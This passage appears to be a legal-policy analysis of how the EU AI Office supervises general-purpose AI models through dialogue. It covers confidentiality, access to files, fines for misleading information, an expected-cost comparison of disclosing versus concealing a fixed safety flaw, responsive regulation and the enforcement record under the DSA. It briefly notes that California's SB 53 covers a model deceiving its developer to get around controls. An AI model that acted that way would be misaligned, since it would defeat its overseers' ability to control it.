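A gap analysis shows where a company's measures differ from the Code, so it also shows the Commission where to look for a breach. A Model Report or a candid remark in a technical compliance dialogue can do the same. Nothing in the AI Act's rules on models stops the Commission from using such information against the company that volunteered it, and the existing protections mainly limit who else can see it.

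### From an informal meeting to a fine

Suppose Quillmere, the fictional Toronto developer, meets informally with the AI Office in February 2028. It presents slides on how it tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and discloses on one of them that the testers had only three days. Three days might be too little under Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation.

The slide could first lead to a formal request. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask for any information it needs to assess compliance. It has to state the purpose of the request, but not what prompted it. It could ask for the full test records and for the emails in which managers agreed on three days. If the answers weren't enough, the Commission could evaluate the model. The implementing regulation allows it to do all of this before it opens proceedings. Something similar may have happened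 in 2026, if Euronews was right that OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests after handing over documents voluntarily.

If the Commission opened proceedings, it could also cite the slide itself in its preliminary findings. In *Dalmine* (2007), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the only relevant criterion for assessing evidence is its reliability. A company's own account of its tests will usually be quite reliable. The Commission may not need the slide, since it would get the same document and the records behind it from a formal request.

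No rule separates dialogue from investigation in the supervision of models, either in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 or in the implementing regulation. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as a tool "to assess compliance", which is also the purpose of a request under Article 91. Quillmere would therefore struggle to argue that the AI Office had received the slide for one purpose and used it for another.

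Even a strict limit on how the information may be used might not protect the developer much. In competition law, the Commission may use what it collects in an investigation only for that investigation. But in *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to open a new investigation to check information it had come across by chance in an earlier one.

For AI systems, if the AI Office decides to start an investigation under Article 75a, in the text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, it must notify the company. The company then learns that the Office suspects it, but the notice doesn't change which statements the Office can use, because the Office can use its powers before that decision. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Office to give a model provider such notice before the preliminary findings.

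Other EU laws protect those who come forward. Under Regulation 376/2014 on aviation safety, member states generally must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Under the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, a company can't face additional obligations for voluntarily reporting a near miss. The AI Act gives comparable protection only to participants in regulatory sandboxes, which are for AI systems. Quillmere could ask the AI Office for a written promise not to use the slides, but the courts protect such promises only within narrow limits.

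Spoken remarks are riskier than slides because the two sides may remember them differently. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must record any interview, formal or informal, that it conducts to collect information for a competition investigation. That duty comes from the competition regulations, and the AI Act has no equivalent for meetings about models. The AI Office's own notes would probably count as internal documents. Under Article 8(5) of the implementing regulation, a provider normally can't see these, though the Commission may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a breach. Quillmere would therefore benefit from keeping its own minutes and sending the Office a copy.

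### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It protects trade secrets, including source code, and doesn't distinguish between information a company had to provide and information it volunteered. The European Commission (2025) promises this protection in paragraph 108 of its guidelines for information it obtains through supervision and monitoring as well as investigations, so the promise extends to informal dialogues.

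According to the Council of the European Union's published text of the AI Act, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year earlier than the power to impose fines, so it also covers what developers disclosed during that first year.

Confidentiality doesn't give developers immunity, though. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the recital behind Article 78, gives the article's aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities, not between authorities and companies. The interests it lists include the effective implementation of the Act and the integrity of administrative proceedings. Article 78 also leaves the Commission free to exchange information with national authorities and to issue warnings.

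Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The limit on requests doesn't cover data that a company volunteers. CCIA Europe complained that the draft implementing regulation disregarded the cybersecurity duty, and asked for a strong provision based on EU data protection law. The final text requires outside experts to maintain security protocols but adds no security rules for the Commission, which remains bound by Article 78.

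#### Access for a company under investigation

Quillmere's slides could also reach a competitor's lawyers. Suppose the Commission brings a case against Tarnholt, another fictional developer, and puts the slides in the file because both companies used the same flawed testing software. Under Article 8 of the implementing regulation, Tarnholt can ask for access to the file once it has received the preliminary findings. Tarnholt itself gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get everything in the file except the authorities' internal papers and correspondence, without redactions.

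These advisers can't be Tarnholt employees. They may not show the documents to Tarnholt, and may use them only for the case and for related proceedings under the AI Act. An adviser who takes a job with Tarnholt or a competitor within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to Quillmere outweighs the document's importance for Tarnholt's defence. CCIA Europe considered the access in the draft too broad and wanted to limit it to people who need to know the information.

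Article 9(2) adds a kind of automatic consent. The Commission must tell whoever supplied a document that it may grant access to that document. Without having to sign anything, those who supplied it voluntarily "agree that access to those documents and that information may be granted".

It is less clear whether this consent covers the slides. The sentence refers to documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings" it has opened, but Quillmere presented its slides at an informal meeting before there was a case against Tarnholt. The Commission could reply that adding an older document to the file counts as obtaining it for the proceedings. The literal reading, which excludes the slides, seems better because Quillmere can hardly have agreed to access in a case that didn't exist.

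Winning that argument wouldn't help Quillmere much. Article 8 gives Tarnholt's advisers access to the file whether or not a document's supplier agreed. Article 9(1), the regulation's own ban on disclosing business secrets, also covers only documents obtained for opened proceedings. On the literal reading, Quillmere would have to rely instead on Article 78 and the redactions under Article 8.

A more practical precaution is to mark business secrets before handing anything over. If Quillmere doesn't identify them when the Commission asks, the Commission may treat the slides as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim of confidentiality, Quillmere has one week to object. The Commission can still decide to disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying Quillmere of that decision. CCIA Europe wanted longer for large or complex sets of documents, but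 the final text keeps the single week. Its general rule on extensions covers only time limits that the Commission sets itself.

#### Requests from the public

A journalist could request slides that a developer volunteered to the AI Office under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is an overriding public interest. The public security exception would probably cover instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. It might not cover a general description of a safety flaw, and the journalist could plausibly argue that the public should know about the flaw.

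The Commission normally has to examine each requested document separately, but the courts allow it to presume that some kinds of file are confidential as a whole. In *Sweden v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted this presumption for EU Pilot, an informal procedure in which the Commission talks to a member state before deciding whether to start infringement proceedings. A technical compliance dialogue with a developer is fairly similar, but it may have no clear end, whereas the presumption for EU Pilot ends when the Commission closes the matter without starting proceedings. No EU court appears to have ruled on access to documents from these dialogues.

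A customer who sues Quillmere can still ask a national court to order Quillmere itself to produce what it sent to the AI Office. EU law forbids such orders for statements in which companies confess to cartels, but the AI Act contains no similar protection.

### Wrong information that nobody requested

Article 101(1)(b), as the European Commission reproduces it, provides for a fine for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It is disputable whether the fine also covers statements that nobody formally requested, such as Quillmere's slides.

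A comparison with the rules on AI systems favours a broad reading of Article 101. Article 99(5), which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, penalises wrong information supplied "in reply to a request". Legislators used the same phrase in 2026 in Article 75c, which covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but Article 101 doesn't contain it. A broad reading would also suit how the Office works, since a false Model Report can mislead it as badly as a false answer to a formal question.

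The implementing regulation provides another argument for the broad reading. Its Article 7(3) requires a provider's voluntary comments on preliminary findings to be correct, complete and not misleading. If Article 101(1)(b) covered only replies to requests under Article 91, there would be no obvious fine for breaking this rule. The argument has limited weight, though, because an implementing regulation can't change the meaning of the Act.

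The narrow reading fits the structure of the Act better. Under Article 91(4), every request must include a warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but a company that volunteers information gets no such warning. Legislators evidently had replies to requests in mind.

The word "incomplete" also suggests that the provision covers replies to a request, because without a request it's hard to say what complete information would be. Read more broadly, the provision could punish Quillmere for volunteering three slides out of forty, even though it could lawfully have sent none. Even Article 75a, which allows fines for wrong voluntary answers about AI systems, applies to replies to a request, and according to the text on EUR-Lex, the request must mention the potential fine.

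A court would probably choose the narrow reading, especially since the law must define offences clearly, but the missing phrase makes this far from certain. The choice of reading matters less for notifications and incident reports, because a seriously false one would arguably breach Article 52 or 55 itself. Under either reading, a lie in an informal dialogue could help prove intent in a case about another breach. It could also allow the Commission to reopen a case it had closed because of that lie.

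The broad reading would mainly hurt companies that make careless mistakes, because Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent. Companies can reduce the risk by labelling estimates and promptly correcting errors.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

A company that receives a formal request has a limited right not to incriminate itself. The right goes back to *Orkem* (1989), in which a chemical company challenged the Commission's questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can require a company to provide facts and documents, even if they help prove a breach. It can't force the company to give answers that amount to an admission, because the Commission must prove the breach itself.

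The Court of First Instance applied this distinction to a suspected steel tube cartel in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* (2001). The company had to answer purely factual questions and hand over existing documents. It didn't have to describe the purpose of its meetings with competitors or the decisions they had taken there.

Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Italian financial regulator had fined a man for insider dealing and for refusing to answer its questions. The Court of Justice held that an authority may not penalise people for staying silent if their answers could expose them to criminal liability or to an administrative penalty of a criminal nature. It added that its rulings on companies could not simply be applied to individuals. Fines under Article 101 fall on providers rather than their employees, so Quillmere would have only the weaker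 right that companies have.

Even that right does little for a company that was never compelled. In a 2002 judgment on a PVC cartel, the Court of Justice held that the right applies only where there is coercion. An invitation to a voluntary meeting isn't coercion. A reminder that the AI Office could send a formal request instead presumably isn't either, because Quillmere could still rely on the right when it answered that request.

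The Commission could argue that the duty to cooperate in Article 53(3) obliges companies to answer informal questions. Those answers would then be compelled, so the limits from *Orkem* should apply to them.

Volunteering information can also make the right less useful later, mainly when a developer volunteers legal conclusions about its own conduct rather than facts. If the Commission asked Quillmere in a formal request whether its tests had breached Article 55, Quillmere could probably refuse to answer. But if it had already emailed the AI Office that its tests "fell short of what the law requires", the Commission could use that email because it would be an existing document. The slide about the three days is less of a problem because it states a fact that Quillmere would have to disclose on request anyway.

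### How long the Commission can act on it

Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years that the European Commission has to impose a fine. The article doesn't list informal talks, and they could restart the period only as part of an investigation.

Only an action by the Commission can restart the five-year period, so Quillmere's own disclosure can't, though the AI Office's reply might. The start of the period doesn't depend on when the Commission learns of a breach. Inadequate testing is probably a continuing breach, so the period would begin once Quillmere tested its model properly, whether or not it told anyone. This gives a company that quietly fixes a problem some reason to wait.

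### A flaw that has harmed nobody

In March 2028, Quillmere's engineers discover that one of the model's filters against cyberattack requests doesn't work in Hungarian. They repair it the same day and rerun the tests in every language. According to the logs, nobody exploited the gap, and a second filter would have caught most attempts. Quillmere reasonably concludes that the safety case in its Model Report still holds, so neither the law nor the Code requires it to report the flaw. But better testing would have found the gap before release, and the Commission could regard the poor testing as a breach of Article 55.

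Quillmere can tell the AI Office now, or wait and see whether the Office finds out. The table uses invented numbers to compare Quillmere's expected costs under each choice. At an assumed annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million.

| | Disclose now | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the AI Office learns of the flaw | 100% | 30% over five years |
| Cost of dealing with its questions, if it learns | €1 million | €2 million |
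| Chance of a fine, if it learns | 10% | 40% |
| Size of the fine | €8 million | €20 million |
| Expected cost | €1.8 million | €3.0 million |

If Quillmere discloses the flaw, its expected cost in millions of euros is 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8. If it waits, the expected cost is 0.3 × (2 + 0.4 × 20) = 3.0. With these numbers, disclosure is €1.2 million cheaper.

Fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. The next table shows the point at which the two options cost the same when one assumption is changed at a time.

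| Assumption | Original value | Equal costs at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of discovery if Quillmere waits | 30% | 18% |
| Chance of a fine after disclosure | 10% | 25% |
| Size of the fine after disclosure | €8 million | €20 million |
| Chance that disclosure leads to a leak costing €40 million | 0% | 3% |

Waiting becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery falls below 18 percent, or if one of the other values rises above the figure in the last column.

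The chance of discovery is especially hard to estimate. An 18 percent chance over five years is only about 4 percent a year, and a filter that Quillmere repaired within a day may well never attract attention. But the AI Office sent security questions to about ten leading developers in August 2026, and a similar request for test results could oblige Quillmere to reveal the flaw. If Quillmere put the chance of discovery at 60 percent, waiting would cost €6 million.

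The example also assumes that the Commission treats a company more leniently if it comes forward. This is perhaps its weakest assumption, because Article 101 doesn't list self-reporting as a mitigating factor and the Commission hasn't published any discount for it. A company that waits but answers truthfully when asked might also get more lenient treatment than the first table assumes. If the Commission treated Quillmere the same whether or not it came forward, waiting would always be cheaper, because disclosure makes discovery certain.

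If the filter were still broken, waiting would be much harder to justify. Someone could exploit the flaw in an attack, which might cause a serious incident that Quillmere would have to report. The AI Office would then learn about the flaw anyway, and would probably ask why Quillmere hadn't fixed it.

The figures also cover only Quillmere. Other developers' filters may have the same gap in Hungarian, and the AI Office can warn them only if it knows about the problem. Disclosure could therefore be worthwhile for the public even when waiting is cheaper for Quillmere, which would bear the risk of a fine while others got much of the benefit.

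## Does supervision by dialogue work, and what do critics object to?

In the example of the Hungarian filter, Quillmere benefited from reporting the flaw only if the AI Office had a fair chance of finding it anyway and was more lenient with companies that came forward. Both conditions are central to the best-known theory of supervision by dialogue, which grew out of research on coal mines and nursing homes.

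### Why a regulator might prefer to talk

Developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does. An official has to know what to ask for to send a useful request for information. In a meeting, however, an engineer can raise a problem that nobody at the Office had thought of.

AI models also change faster than rules. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology moves too quickly for detailed regulations to keep up. He added that persuasion takes few resources, since mining inspectors who prefer to punish spend more time in court than in mines.

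Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe nursing homes that agreed to costly improvements even where authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers said they agreed because it was the law or because it was best for the residents. But companies that care mainly about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The book cites Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with US price controls during the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment.

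### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of responses. In one version, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves up to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and finally loss of a licence. Most cases should end at the bottom, because companies can see what comes next. If a company starts to cooperate again, the regulator forgives it and moves back down.

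The political scientist John Scholz reached a similar conclusion by treating regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Tit-for-tat often works well in such games. A player using it cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates, and forgives once the other side cooperates again.

Whether cooperation lasts depends heavily on how likely the AI Office is to notice cheating. Suppose, hypothetically, that honest cooperation costs Quillmere €2 million a year, cheating while the Office trusts it costs €1 million, and open conflict, which starts the year after the Office notices and lasts for the rest of the period, costs €4 million. Over two years, cheating is cheaper on average if the Office has less than a 67 percent chance of noticing in the first year. Over ten years, it is cheaper only if the chance is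 below about 9 percent a year. A long relationship therefore makes cooperation much easier to sustain, unless the regulator hardly ever checks.

The regulator also needs several sanctions of different strengths. Braithwaite gives the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Broadcasters know it can hardly ever do so. Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that strong sanctions also cost money and demand a lot of the state.

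The AI Act gives the Commission sanctions ranging from mild to severe, with some gaps in the middle. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on would be about as hard politically as closing a television station, so much depends on the lesser sanctions. But the Commission can't fine a model provider for each day it refuses to answer, and can't use Article 93 to order a better risk assessment.

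Escalating step by step can also be too slow. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that a regulator facing potentially catastrophic risks may need to go straight to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. The AI Act mostly allows this, since the Commission doesn't have to try dialogue first.

The evidence that the pyramid works is decent but indirect. Braithwaite conceded that he couldn't tell from his data on 96 Australian agencies which of them best achieved their goals. *Responsive regulation*, on his website, lists later studies in support, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime and many papers on tax. Braithwaite is hardly a neutral judge of his own theory, and none of the listed titles concerns AI.

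### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In mid-2026, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

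The safety unit has roughly four people for each of the ten or so leading developers that received the security questions of August 2026. The same people also have to read Model Reports, follow up on incidents and prepare evaluations.

More staff should arrive, but not immediately. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 extra positions across the two units during 2027. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story, says an expansion by 38 people is already under way. Soares says the Commission had only proposed those posts, which depend on the 2027 budget.

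If the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 110 people. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The shortfall would be more than 50, because the two units also deal with AI systems.

Recruitment may be as much of a problem as the budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two employees left the office for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

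A small staff is an argument for dialogue, because litigation takes so much time. It is also the main reason to doubt that dialogue will work, because a company is less likely to be candid with an office that can't check its answers.

### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has more experience with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It directly supervises the largest platforms, whose main duties began to apply in August 2023. Like the AI Act, the DSA requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their own products and lets the Commission demand information, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

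The Commission took more than two years to issue its first DSA fine. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks and advertising records (Alaphilippe, 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 (The Paypers, *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*). In July, it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far (Mondaq, *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers*). AliExpress apparently intends to appeal.

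Two other cases ended in commitments. In 2024, TikTok promised to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's promise to provide easily accessible complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026)).

| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
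| TikTok, rewards programme | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 4 |
| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| X, checkmarks and advertising | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta, complaints handling | April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |

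Other cases are still open. The European Commission (2026) reported in its November round-up a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. It also preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

Commitments can be the quickest way to end a case, but Meta's commitments took longer than any of the three fines. TikTok presumably settled quickly because it only had to give up one new feature.

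The Temu case is the most useful comparison for AI models because the Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment. The Commission sent its first formal request in June 2024, opened proceedings four months later and imposed the fine 23 months after that first request. At the same pace, the AI Office's requests of August 2026 would lead to proceedings in late December and a fine in July 2028. The Commission's reported plan to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would fit this timetable. By mid-2028, though, both companies will probably have replaced the models concerned several times.

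The Commission also checked Temu's own account against outside evidence. An independent organisation bought products on the platform, and a high proportion of the chargers it tested failed basic safety tests. Temu's assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. An evaluation under Article 92 could test a developer's Model Report in much the same way, but it would require rarer skills than testing a charger.

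Lawfare argues that platforms began to take the DSA more seriously when the Commission sent requests and published preliminary findings, well before the first fine. The claim is plausible and would support the pyramid theory, but Lawfare cites no data for it.

### Dependence on companies' goodwill

In May 2026, The Decoder wrote that EU regulators depended on AI companies to volunteer access. Among public authorities, only the UK institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly. The Commission can reply that it has been able to demand access since August.

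That answers the legal part of the objection, but in practice the AI Office still learns about a model mainly from what its developer writes. Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell noted in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on compute use and test results.

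The incidents of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily reported some of them before the Commission could require answers. But outsiders discovered others, so the AI Office did not learn of every incident through voluntary reporting.

Companies must also believe that the Commission would use its powers. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Temu and AliExpress fines are weak evidence of how the Commission handles this pressure, because both platforms have Chinese owners. The X fine shows that the Commission will fine an American company, but Alaphilippe notes that it announced the decision in a simple press release on a Friday afternoon.

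### Unequal treatment

A company in regular contact with the AI Office can learn how the Office interprets the Code and correct a weak test before the Office opens a case. For a company outside the dialogues, the first serious contact may be a formal request, like the copyright requests of August 2026.

Ayres and Braithwaite would defend treating companies differently, because their pyramid is meant to respond to how each company behaves. That defence works only if every company can get a dialogue with the AI Office. The Office concentrates on the most advanced models, and a small provider may have nobody to send to Brussels, so it might look uncooperative when it is only short of staff.

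Developers seem to have gained little so far from talking to the AI Office, because leading developers in close contact with it received formal questions too. The advantage could grow if the Office starts settling cases informally.

### No public record

Outsiders can't see what the AI Office asks for in a dialogue, what the developer promises or whether it keeps the promise. Lawfare warns that if dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

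Defenders of confidentiality usually reply that companies speak more freely in private, and that publishing a model's weaknesses could help attackers. These are good reasons to keep technical details secret, but poor ones for withholding the number of dialogues, their subjects or the changes that followed. The AI Office already publishes accounts of its meetings with the Signatory Taskforce, so some openness is possible.

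The Commission has taken secrecy rather far under the DSA. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), it applies a general presumption of non-disclosure to its evidence, including its requests for information. It did not publish the X decision either. When Alaphilippe's organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why, the Commission replied that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". By then, the US House of Representatives had published the decision as part of a campaign against EU digital rules.

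### Regulatory capture

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Ayres and Braithwaite take this risk seriously because the conditions that help cooperation also help capture. The study of Australian agencies found that regulators were more cooperative when they supervised few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. All but the last of these conditions describe the AI Office's work with leading developers fairly well. The study also suggested, based on data the book calls highly speculative, that corruption was more likely in agencies that combined close cooperation with regular sanctions.

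One remedy is to rotate staff, but this sacrifices expertise that the AI Office can hardly spare. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to bring in a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and could itself sue the company. An early critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objected that their book underrates the subtle influence of interest groups and that its remedies would probably not make regulation serve the public better.

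The AI Office has adopted a much weaker version. The European Commission has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. An Advisory Forum also heard about the Office's enforcement work on 16 November 2026 and has a co-chair from a digital rights organisation, according to Uuk. None of these measures lets outsiders take part in a technical compliance dialogue.

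There is no public evidence that developers have captured the AI Office. Its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they haven't, though capture would more likely lead the Office to leave some questions unasked.

### Uncertainty for developers

The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in August 2026 that it was hard to predict how the AI Office would use its powers. A developer doesn't know how much informal cooperation is enough, when the Office will consider a dialogue insufficient, or what it gains by voluntarily reporting bad news.

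Supporters of dialogue can reply that precise rules for a fast-moving technology would soon be outdated, and that developers can ask the AI Office when a rule is unclear. The Commission may also have little sympathy for the complaint. Alaphilippe reports that when X argued it needed more guidelines on the DSA, the Commission answered that the law was enforceable as it stood.

The Commission hasn't said when a dialogue ends or how it will treat voluntary disclosures. Rapid technological change is a fair excuse for vague safety standards, but it doesn't explain these omissions, which concern the Commission's own conduct and have little to do with how models develop.

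### Testing agreements and California's law

The United States and the United Kingdom have relied on voluntary agreements under which government institutes test models, sometimes before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither country's institute supervises developers or can fine them.

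California took the opposite approach with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

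| | EU | US and UK testing agreements | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report incidents | Yes, "without undue delay" | No general duty | Yes, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Government access to models | On demand since August 2026 | If the developer agrees | No power to demand it |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

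The testing agreements make it safer for developers to be candid. If Quillmere told the UK institute that it had tested its model for only three days, the institute couldn't fine it. The UK's early access to Mythos suggests that companies value this protection, or perhaps the institute's technical skill. But a developer can refuse access to a worrying model, and the institute can't penalise it for refusing.

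SB 53 sets clear deadlines in law, while the EU's specific deadlines come from a voluntary code. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. It is narrower on the theft of model weights, which counts only if it results in death or injury, so the theft from Quillmere would not have qualified. California also can't test a model to check its developer's claims.

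The EU's mixed approach can obtain more information than either a testing agreement or SB 53, and it has much stronger sanctions behind it. But developers face more risk when they speak openly than they would under a testing agreement, and less certainty than under SB 53.

### Proposals for a firmer footing

Most organised demands are for tougher enforcement. Before August 2026, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The November open letter asks the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of steps, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech trade report, eight think tanks have also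 backed the figure of 160 staff.

In Lawfare, Joel Christoph suggests that the AI Office routinely send formal requests to every signatory and use binding commitments early and openly. Routine requests would reduce unequal treatment, because receiving one would no longer signal distrust. They would also create more paperwork for the office, which has few people to read it.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI now answers to both the AI Office and the Commission's DSA team. Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a think tank, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

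A published protocol for dialogues would address several objections. It could specify who attends, who keeps the minutes, what the AI Office publishes afterwards and how a dialogue ends. The Commission could adopt one without changing the AI Act. The November letter contains no request for one, and the idea has no obvious sponsor.

The Commission could also protect early disclosure fairly easily by publishing fixed reductions in fines for developers that report their own shortcomings, as it did for cartels in its Leniency Notice. These reductions would limit its discretion and give Quillmere a reason to disclose its Hungarian flaw. They would also fit the advice to forgive companies that cooperate. Developers would presumably welcome them, while groups that want tougher enforcement might fear an amnesty for careless testing. A reasonable compromise would exclude cases of serious harm and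 require the developer to fix the problem.

The most far-reaching option would be a binding act that moved the Code's deadlines and Model Reports into the AI Act, or required developers to report near misses. SB 53 shows that a legislature can write deadlines for reporting incidents into law, but the EU has only just amended its Act, mainly to delay and simplify rules. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided in September whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic cost.
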